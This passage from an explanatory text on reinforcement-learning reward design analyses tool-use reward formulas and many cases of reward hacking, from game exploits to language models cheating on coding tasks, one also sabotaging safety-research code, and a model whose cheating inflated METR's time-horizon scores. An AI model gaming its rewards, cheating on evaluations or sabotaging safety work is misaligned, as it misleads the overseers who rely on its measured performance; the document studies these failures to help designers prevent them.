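For a signal that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, this equals √((1 − p)/p). If 90 percent of rollouts are correct and 50 percent have the right format, the values are 0.33 and 1, so correctness gets a quarter of the weight and format gets three quarters. The method recalculates the weights at every training step.

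The weights measure how much rollouts still vary, which may have little to do with what the designer cares about. He and colleagues let designers multiply the weights by fixed priorities. The coefficient of variation (CV) also depends on where a signal's scale starts. He and colleagues shift signals that can be negative so that the lowest possible score is about zero. If a signal averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, its CV is 0.2 when the lowest possible score is −3 and 0.083 when it is −10, even if no rollout ever scores that low. A rare but severe penalty could therefore reduce its signal's weight.

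They tested these methods on two small models that learned to call tools with a format reward and a correctness reward:

| Overall accuracy (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.25 | 34.57 |
| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 |
| GRPO with stage-aware weights | 33.53 | 36.35 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 |
| GDPO with stage-aware weights | 34.02 | 36.62 |

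GDPO scored 1.27 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model and 0.69 points lower on the larger one. Stage-aware weights improved the score in all four comparisons, by between 0.08 and 1.04 points. Each score is an average of four test runs, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training. GDPO addresses a real mathematical problem, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement from either GDPO or stage-aware weights.

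### A reward with five parts

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained models on 20 working services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, with 343 tools between them. The services keep track of what the model does, so a transfer lowers an account's balance and a later payment may fail. Each ordinary task has a reference solution, and the reward compares the model's calls with it:

| Component | Weight | What it measures |
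|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | Whether each call names a real tool, includes the required parameters and runs without error |
| Coverage | 0.5 | The share of reference steps completed in the right order |
| Tool name | 0.2 | The share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution |
| Argument values | 0.1 | The share of values that match the reference, in calls that match a reference step |
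| Efficiency | 0.15 | A penalty for calls over a budget |

Coverage alone would encourage the model to make as many calls as possible, since each one might match a required step. The efficiency score counters this:

efficiency = −0.5 × (calls over budget) / budget

The budget is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. Each call beyond that subtracts 0.15 × 0.5/6, or 0.0125 points, while completing one of four required steps adds 0.125 points for coverage. Ten calls over budget therefore lower the reward as much as missing one step.

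The tool-name score can lower the reward much more than the efficiency penalty does, even for calls within the budget. If the model makes the four reference calls and tries two other tools, it gets no efficiency penalty. But only four of its six calls use a reference tool, so the tool-name score falls by a third and the reward by 0.067 points, which is more than the efficiency penalty for five calls over budget. Designers who want to leave room for exploration need to check every component that divides by the number of calls.

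The researchers removed each component in turn and retrained a model with 4 billion parameters. These are the changes in its scores on three tests of tool use:

| Change to the reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| No coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| No efficiency penalty | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −5.7 |
| No tool-name score | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −9.2 |
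| No argument-value score | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Efficiency penalty without the extra budget | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −9.3 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues found that removing the efficiency penalty lowered the total score over three tests by 5.7 points. Keeping the penalty but allowing no calls beyond the number in the reference solution lowered it by 9.3. On these results, a penalty with too tight a budget was worse than no penalty. The paper credits the efficiency penalty and the tool-name score with about 9 points each, also summed over the three tests, but the figure for the penalty comes from tightening the budget rather than removing the penalty.

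The evidence for ranking the components is weak. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the training conversations, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 points lower on BFCL Multi-Turn, nearly as large a change as any in that column. The full reward raised that model's BFCL score by 10.2 points, but raised three other models' scores by only 0.1 to 3.7 points.

### Products and large penalties

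Liu's financial assistant has to choose the right tools, fill in their parameters and obey rules such as never promising a return on an investment. Its reward adds four scores, for format, correctness, efficiency and compliance. The correctness score is itself a product:

correctness = valid tool names × coverage of required tools × parameter accuracy

The first factor is 0 if the model invents a tool name and 1 otherwise, so an invented tool makes the product 0 however good the parameters are. When Liu replaced the product with a sum, the share of tool calls with errors rose from 15 to 22 percent, and the share of completed tasks fell from 88 to 80 percent. A simple reward for success or failure did slightly better than the sum, with 21 percent errors and 82 percent completion, so the extra detail helped only when the scores were multiplied.

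The efficiency score is added separately from this product. It is 1 when the model takes the fewest possible steps and falls to 0 when it takes twice as many. On a task that needs four steps, a rollout that makes one valid but useless call earns 2 points, 1 for format and 1 for efficiency. A rollout that does everything correctly in eight steps also earns 2, 1 for format and 1 for correctness. Liu's agent didn't end up making useless calls, perhaps because a correct rollout with no wasted steps earns 3. Multiplying efficiency by correctness would remove the efficiency reward for useless calls.

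Breaking a rule subtracts 10 points, so even an otherwise perfect rollout scores −7, below any rollout that obeys the rules. Liu found that a penalty of 5 was too weak and that 20 did no better than 10.

GRPO can explain why a larger penalty didn't help. Suppose three rollouts obey the rules and earn 3, 2.5 and 2 points, and a fourth is perfect except that it breaks one:

| Penalty | Advantage of the rule-breaking rollout | Gap between the best and worst of the others |
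|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −1.73 | 0.24 |
| 20 | −1.73 | 0.12 |

A larger penalty hardly increases the pressure against breaking the rule, because it also increases the standard deviation. But each doubling of the penalty halves the difference between good and mediocre rollouts in the same group. The arithmetic doesn't explain why a penalty of 5 was too weak, since any penalty above 3 already ranks every rollout that breaks the rule below those that don't.

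The penalty also depends on a checker that can detect violations, for which Liu used a list of forbidden patterns and a small classifier. When asked about a client's withdrawals, the agent reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and that the adviser should monitor her emotional state. The checker did not flag this speculation. Compliance officers then compared pairs of answers, and further training on their choices taught the model to leave such speculation out. The final system broke rules in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the older system it replaced, but the penalty can't explain the whole difference because the final system also had this further training. The results come from one researcher and a private set of 500 queries, so other people can't check them.

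### Charging for searches

Xie and colleagues wanted web-research agents to stop running searches that added nothing. Their reward is a product of three factors:

R = correctness × tool efficiency × token efficiency

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. The other two factors compare each rollout with the cheapest correct one in its group. If a rollout makes C calls and the cheapest makes C_min, its tool efficiency is

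2e⁻ˣ / (e⁻ˣ + 1), where x = (C − C_min) / C_min

The rollout with the fewest calls in its group scores 1. One with twice as many calls scores 0.54, and one with three times as many scores 0.24. Token efficiency uses the same formula. Because the formula compares rollouts within a group, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many searches a question should take.

If the four correct rollouts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls are equally long, their rewards are 1, 0.54, 0.24 and 0.09. Their advantages are 1.54, 0.20, −0.66 and −1.08, compared with 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under a fixed penalty per call. GRPO removes the overall size of a penalty but keeps the relative differences between rollouts, and this curve favours the 2-call rollout more strongly than a fixed penalty does.

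If one rollout answers correctly without any tools, C_min is zero, and Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant, such as 0.00000001, to avoid dividing by zero. A correct rollout with even one call is then so far above the minimum that its reward is practically zero, the same as for a wrong answer. This is reasonable if the model can reliably answer without tools, but if the answer was a guess, the rollouts that checked it lose nearly all their reward. Adding 1 to the denominator instead would still favor fewer calls, but a single call would no longer reduce the reward to practically zero.

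The researchers tested the gate and the efficiency factors on a 30-billion-parameter model, using four sets of difficult questions. Each entry gives accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds:

| Questions | Full reward | No efficiency factors | No correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.9%, 20.13 | 64.1%, 25.42 | 13.6%, 0.07 |
| BrowseComp | 32.8%, 47.22 | 33.9%, 74.10 | 0.7%, 0.20 |
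| XBench-DeepSearch | 77.0%, 10.87 | 78.0%, 15.54 | 44.0%, 1.42 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8%, 19.51 | 28.3%, 31.05 | 12.4%, 1.17 |

Without the gate, the model almost stopped using tools, but the amount it wrote fell less sharply. Xie and colleagues describe its answers as immediate and empty, yet it still wrote an average of 4,239 tokens per question on GAIA, compared with 7,237 under the full reward.

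The efficiency factors cut the number of rounds by 21 to 37 percent. Accuracy was about half a point to one point lower on three of the four sets and 5.8 points higher on GAIA. This trade-off is good for most uses, though a user who needs the best possible answer might prefer the extra searches. The reward counts every tool call the same, but Xie and colleagues note that real tools differ in price and delay.

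### Paying for more tool use

Some models use their tools too little. Luo and colleagues give 1 point for a correct mathematical answer and, if the model ran code at least once, a bonus of

min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 × number of calls)

The paper describes this as a reward for using tools efficiently, but it increases with every call up to the ninetieth. A correct answer earns 1.11 points with one call and 1.41 with 31 calls.

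They compared three versions of the reward, each trained for 100 steps from the same starting model:

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no bonus | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| Bonus for all answers | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 62.6% | 6.3 |

The gated bonus scored highest, but the two competitions in this test have only about 30 questions each, so its 1.2-point lead over the ungated bonus is less than one question out of 60. The experiment is better evidence that a small gated bonus does no harm than that the gate improves accuracy.

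One reason the bonus didn't lead to endless calls may be that Luo and colleagues discard groups in which every answer is correct. Suppose two rollouts succeed with 2 and 8 calls and two fail. The successful ones earn 1.12 and 1.18, and their advantages are 0.95 and 1.05, so the six extra calls make little difference. If all four were correct, the bonus alone would determine their ranking.

Nong and colleagues pay for extra searching because their search engine is sensitive to wording. A sensible query can miss a page that uses another spelling of a name, so the agent needs to try again. The judge's grade, y, is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the reward for the answer is 0.9y. The search bonus is

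min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × 0.9y

The bonus stops growing at 30 calls and is zero for a worthless answer. It can't make a worse grade outrank a better one: a mostly correct answer, graded 0.75, earns at most 0.776 points with the bonus, while a fully correct answer earns at least 0.9. Among answers with the same grade, though, the rollout with the most calls still ranks first, up to the cap.

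To discourage padding, the reward also subtracts 0.05 points for each repetition the program detects, up to 0.5. A single repetition cancels the bonus for about 11 calls on a fully correct answer. The penalty only works if the program detects reworded but pointless queries as repetitions.

The trained 9-billion-parameter model answered 59.8 percent of XBench questions correctly, up from 51.1 percent. On two other question sets, accuracy rose from 32.0 to 35.9 percent and from 36.4 to 38.5 percent. Nong and colleagues also allowed longer rollouts and removed old search results from the model's context. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 67 to almost 100 percent, so these gains can't be credited to the search bonus alone.

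Whether a designer should penalize or reward tool calls depends on how the model behaves before training. Xie and colleagues started with an agent that searched far too much, while Nong and colleagues were concerned about agents that stop before trying a reworded query.

### When a model stops calling its tools

A model can stop using its tools even when the reward doesn't penalize tool calls. Yang and colleagues first trained their video model on examples in which an agent looks closely at several stretches of a video, after which the model averaged 2.50 tool calls per rollout. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Tool calls almost disappeared within seven training steps and averaged 0.02 per rollout over the whole run.

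The model received frames selected from the whole video before it decided whether to use the tool, and these were often enough to answer the question. The reward was for correct answers, so rollouts with and without tools earned about the same. The model therefore had no consistent reason to keep calling the tool when answering without it was easier. Its accuracy rose slightly on three of six tests and fell slightly on the other three.

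Formatting caused a separate problem. When sampling tokens with some randomness during training, the model often reverted to a tool-call format it had learned earlier, which the program couldn't read. This alone doesn't explain the loss of tool use, because the average format score was 0.13 both before and after GRPO.

Under the same training, an older model with weaker habits of tool use showed the opposite pattern, keeping its format almost perfectly but never calling a tool. Yang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with tools helps a model explore them but interferes with a new format, though the two models also differ in other ways.

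To remedy this, they fixed the first tokens of each response, rewarded complete formatting, penalised unfinished reasoning and rewarded well-formed tool calls. They also changed the task itself by varying the number of frames the model received at the start, choosing 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 at random for each question. With only four frames, the model often needs a closer look, so a rollout that uses the tool can earn more than one that doesn't.

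| Training | Average calls | Format score | Accuracy on LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.50 | 0.13 | 58.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 0.13 | 57.5% |
| GRPO with format changes | 0.19 | 0.35 | 59.6% |
| GRPO with varied frames | 1.36 | 0.10 | 58.4% |
| All changes | 0.21 | 0.41 | 60.4% |
| All changes except the tool reward | 0.04 | 0.33 | 57.2% |

Of the GRPO versions, the one that varied the frames without the format changes used tools the most, but it was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on four of the six tests. The version with all the changes was more accurate than ordinary GRPO on every test, by 0.1 to 2.9 points.

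The number of tool calls during training also poorly predicted the finished model's behavior. Training rollouts averaged 0.21 calls each. In the final tests, where the model always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, it called the tool on nearly every question and usually requested about three or four stretches at once. Random sampling during training had probably disrupted many of the calls it would otherwise have made.

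### Rewards for working in parallel

Yang and colleagues use copies of the same model to examine different stretches of a video at the same time. The reward trains only the main agent's decisions about where to look and how to combine the results. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model also has a main agent that gives work to parallel sub-agents, but the sub-agents stay fixed while the main agent learns.

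Kimi K2.5's reward includes auxiliary terms that encourage the main agent to delegate parts of a task, and their weights fall to zero during training. Early on, these terms help as other exploration bonuses do, because a model that has never delegated can't learn when delegating helps. If they lasted, the main agent could earn reward by splitting up tasks that it could do just as well alone.

With GRPO, the terms in this schedule are unlikely to fade smoothly. If every rollout in a group succeeds equally well, a bonus of 0.001 per sub-agent has practically the same effect as a bonus of 0.1, because GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks with the bonus. The bonus stops affecting such groups only when the designer removes it or makes its weight so small that rounding or the algorithm's constants outweigh it.

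## How agents exploit glitches and loopholes

Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible, and many use glitches, such as a gap between two walls that lets the player skip half a level. Using the gap is good play when only time counts, but an agent that does so is useless to a studio training it to find out how hard the level is. Speedrunning communities rank runs with and without glitches separately, and a reward function also has to distinguish between them.

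Suppose a level takes 300 seconds to play in full and 40 seconds through a gap that skips rooms, and finishing earns 1,000 points minus 1 for each second. The full run earns 700 points and the glitched run earns 960, which is the right ranking if the goal is a speedrun. A studio that wants the whole level played could subtract 100 points for skipping rooms, but the glitched run would still earn 860, so the penalty works only if it is above 260 points. The studio could avoid this calculation by awarding points only after the agent passes five checkpoints in order. The run through the gap would then earn nothing, though a glitch between two checkpoints would still save time.

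An unexpected solution may also be what the designer hoped for. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, compare agents that exploit simulator bugs with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to play that type of move on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake, but the move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Leike and colleagues argue that telling such a move from a bug exploit requires knowing what the user intended.

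The same behaviour can be a discovery or a loophole, depending on the designer's goal. In standard walking tasks, an attempt ends when the simulated humanoid's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues recount how Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground, which the researchers had thought impossible. This was a discovery for their purpose, but a designer who wants a robot to walk would put the rule back.

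### Faults in the physics

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team earned or lost points.

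The first version of the play area had no edges. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty for going too far outside it. The published penalty is 10 points. If it applied only once, an agent could still gain by running away, since staying hidden for the remaining 144 steps earns 144 points. A penalty of this size therefore has to apply at every step spent outside.

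With the boundary in place, the teams developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock those too. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million total episodes, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

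This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. Agents could also grab a box, which bound them to it, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and push itself along, and the box moved with it.

The fault lay in the environment rather than the reward, since the seekers' task was to find the hiders and surfing helped them do it. The designers could have fixed the environment by letting agents apply the force only while on the ground. In the published sequence, the hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building their shelter. This was only a partial solution, and their reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

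Competition can correct an exploit in this way only if the exploit hurts an opponent who can stop it. It also rewards both sides for finding glitches. The hiders, for example, discovered that they could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach.

Some simulators are neural networks trained to imitate an environment, with no hand-written physics. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018; also described by Dharna and colleagues) trained one to imitate the shooting game *Doom*, then trained an agent inside it. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. These movements have no such effect in the real game, so a policy that depends on them would score well in training but fail in the game, because it steers towards situations where the network's predictions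 are wrong.

### Faulty success checks

An agent can also meet the test for success without succeeding, even if it doesn't exploit the physics. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play *Minecraft*, first by imitating people in online videos and then by reinforcement learning. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. The agent used a simulated mouse and keyboard at 20 frames per second. At that speed, a proficient person takes about 970 actions to make planks and a crafting table, which is needed to make further tools.

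The reward function gave points for obtaining certain items. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The player had spent no materials on this phantom item and could not use it, but the reward function still counted it. An agent that got its crafting table this way could not make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one.

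The shortcut mainly benefits an agent that is not yet good at the next step. Suppose a crafting table and a pickaxe earn 1 point each, and the phantom table saves time worth 0.2 points. Building the real table then earns more only if the agent goes on to make the pickaxe more than 20% of the time. An agent below that rate earns more from phantom tables, and it gets no practice at making pickaxes while it collects them.

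The researchers saw this in the agent they had trained on the full range of videos. An agent with extra training on the first few minutes of play, when people reliably build tables and simple tools, did not fall into the trap, even though the researchers reported no change to the reward or the game. They attribute this to the agent starting out better at basic crafting, which fits the calculation above but remains a hypothesis. The reward could also have been fixed directly by rewarding crafting events, because the game does not register a phantom item as one.

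A more elaborate example comes from NetHack, the dungeon game in which agents camped on the early levels for points. To give an agent some common sense about the game, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked a language model to compare pairs of on-screen messages and choose the better one. They then trained a reward model, a network that outputs a reward for each message, to agree with those choices. One test was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, for a reward of 50 points. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

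Their agent appeared to succeed about 30 percent of the time according to the 2023 paper, or 40 percent according to a separate account by Dharna and colleagues. When the researchers looked at the runs, they found that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, and every monster then keeps changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The success check tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent but didn't account for hallucinations, so it awarded the points.

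If every success came about this way, the agent never completed the intended task. Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix. A check based on the game's internal record of the Oracle's location, instead of what the player sees, would not have been affected by the hallucination.

The language model's judgements seem reasonable. An agent trained on them alone lived longer, killed more monsters and even scored higher than one trained on the game score. Klissarov and colleagues call it misalignment by composition when an agent trained on a sensible intrinsic reward plus a task reward fails at the task. Designers therefore cannot test each signal separately and assume that the sum is safe. The researchers also suspect that earlier agents, which faced the same faulty check, missed the trick because they explored too poorly to find it.

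A person may also judge whether the agent has succeeded. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the reward by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

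### Gaps between the agent and the game

To train an agent on an existing game, researchers write a software layer, often called a wrapper, that passes the agent's actions to the game and returns observations and rewards. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the wrapper let agents control their units only within a certain area. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without shaping, rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the experimenters watched some battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area, at which point the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently for them.

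Agents can also exploit a reward given only for victory. The shield farming came from a shaping reward for damage, whereas these agents had no shaping reward. The victories were real, but the agents were rewarded even when the built-in AI had won them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could not step in.

### Choosing what to repair

Most of these exploits could have been stopped from either side:

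| Exploit | Possible change to the reward | Possible change to the environment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away forever | Penalise leaving the area | Build walls | Researchers did both |
| Box surfing | Penalise riding on boxes | Allow movement only on the ground | The hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Phantom crafting | Reward crafting events | Fix the recipe book | A different starting policy avoided it |
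| Hallucinated Oracle | Check the Oracle's true position | Remove hallucination from the task | No reported repair |
| Handing over control | Penalise leaving the area | Keep the built-in AI out | Researchers changed the environment |

Changing the environment to make an exploit impossible is more reliable than penalizing it, because a penalty works only if the designer detects the exploit every time and makes the penalty larger than the agent's gain. But designers can't always change the environment. They may not be able to edit a commercial game, and a real machine has features that no one can remove.

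A designer can sometimes prevent an exploit by limiting the agent's actions. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor using its magnetic coils. The first agent to keep the plasma stable for two seconds did so with coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Human engineers knew to avoid those coils, so nobody had written the rule down. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers never to do it again. The researchers removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

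### When a reward function is hackable

These cases raise the question of whether a designer could write a training reward that no agent could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what that would require. They call the task metric the true reward and the training reward the proxy. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected return under the two. The pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

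J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A training reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the reward while making the task metric worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward is unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the training reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. This reward is unhackable among robots that follow a fixed list of rooms, because no list gets a higher training reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic then gets a higher reward than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the second robot.

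Small differences in value can matter as much as missing rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 point for each is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable because the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen (2 versus 1) but are worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3).

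The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For example, when the training reward leaves out the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the training reward and the task metric. A second robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, averages 0.9 on the training reward and 1.9 on the task metric. The first robot gets the higher training reward, even though the owner would choose the second.

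Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often, after discounting, the policy takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities can make that shift. Restricting the agent to policies that already score close to the best on the training reward, or to policies that are almost deterministic, does not prevent this.

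Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a speed or efficiency signal fails if it changes the ranking. Nearly every weighted sum a designer would use is hackable by this definition.

If the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, such as the fixed cleaning lists, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither useless nor equivalent to the task metric. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or how hard the algorithm optimises.

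The theorem shows that bad trades exist, but it doesn't show that an agent will find them in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes and solve climate change, even though no agent will come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. The label also applies to nearly every reward function, so it can't help a designer choose between two of them.

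Laidlaw and colleagues offered a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), covering only training rewards that correlate with the task metric under some reference policy. This excludes rewards unrelated to the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition to say that such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the task metric than the reference policy.

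Whether the delivery robot is reward hacking depends on the reference it is compared with. With a step penalty of 0.004, the best policy takes the risky route and delivers 80 percent of its parcels. If the designer judges by deliveries, this is reward hacking compared with a robot that takes the safe route and delivers 95 percent, but an improvement over the clumsy beginner that delivers 20 percent. This definition matches how people usually talk about failure, but the designer has to decide what performance to expect before applying it.

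### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

Whether an agent finds a bad trade depends partly on its ability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to test this systematically. They wrote nine flawed training rewards for four simulations, covering road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

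In five of the nine cases, the task metric fell while the training reward rose. Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types:

| Flaw in the reward | Cases tested | Cases where the task metric fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right signals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, taken over too small an area | 1 | 1 |

In these nine cases, choosing the wrong measure did more harm than choosing the wrong weight. That is too few cases to establish a rule, and the result depends on how wrong the researchers made the weights. For example, Pleines and colleagues' *Pokémon Red* agent stopped making progress when a single weight was ten times too large.

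In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars during training. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road, where it didn't slow the other cars.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earned more reward. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 20 metres per second, and letting a twentieth join slows everyone to 17. If the twentieth car stays stationary on the slip road instead, the average speed falls only to 19, so the reward favours leaving it there. A reward based on average journey time would favour merging. Over one kilometre, merging gives every car a journey of about 59 seconds. If the twentieth car stays put, the other 19 take 50 seconds each, but its own journey lasts until the simulation ends. With a limit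 of 600 seconds, that one car raises the average to 77.5 seconds.

In four of the five cases, the change was abrupt. Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones adopted a different strategy and the task metric dropped sharply. This could not have been predicted from the smaller networks' results, or by checking whether the two measures usually agree, because in most cases they were positively correlated even while the agent was exploiting the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

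Greater ability did not always lead to worse results. In *Riverraid*, the player flies a plane and shoots enemies. One training reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the task metric was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

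Some of the other failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true goal. In the diabetes simulation, the training reward measured the patient's health risk, and the task metric was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger networks' policy, even though the researchers counted it as misaligned.

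These networks were small and learned from scratch, so we can't infer anything about current systems from the sizes at which they changed strategy. Later cases fit the same pattern. Yadav and colleagues' flawed navigation reward held back the large network much more than the small one, and the hallucinating NetHack agent was also the first to make any progress on its task. However, neither study was designed to test how ability affects reward hacking, and both changed other things at the same time.

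### Language-model agents

Pretraining teaches a language model a good deal about what people want, but a gap remains between the training reward and the task metric. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward. When Xie and colleagues removed the correctness gate, for example, their web-research model almost stopped searching.

Models that judge other models are another common weak point. Dharna and colleagues describe a system meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles for every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described its simple code as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels, so the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by giving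 the labelling model the code without the comments.

In a separate project, researchers searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, using a classifier to score each response. The search also found prompts that led the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe, and these filled the results. Replacing the score with a judge that compared responses made the system more resistant to this error. In both projects, the researchers traced the fault to the scoring step and changed that step.

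OpenAI researchers trained a language model too far on a reward model for positive sentiment, and it steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. The behaviour clearly came from maximising that score, but why the score favoured weddings is uncertain. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggested that a weak sentiment model would classify weddings as positive more confidently than other happy events, though nobody has reported a test of that explanation.

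A flawed reward may also affect behaviour beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code for safety research.

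When the researchers prevented the cheating, the other misbehaviour did not follow, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating and collecting the rewards. The flawed reward therefore explains the cheating, but its spread to other misbehaviour also depended on how the training text presented the cheating. Because the researchers supplied the information about how to cheat, the study does not show how often a model would start cheating by itself.

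For finished commercial models, the link to reward design is weaker. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. As in speedrunning, the scorer must decide whether to count exploits, and here the decision changes the result more than twentyfold. METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are doubtful even as measures of what the model can do by cheating.

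These figures show that the model cheated often enough to matter, but not why it cheated. Training with rewards that the model could earn by cheating would produce this behaviour, but METR tested the finished model and did not vary its training, so it did not test this explanation.

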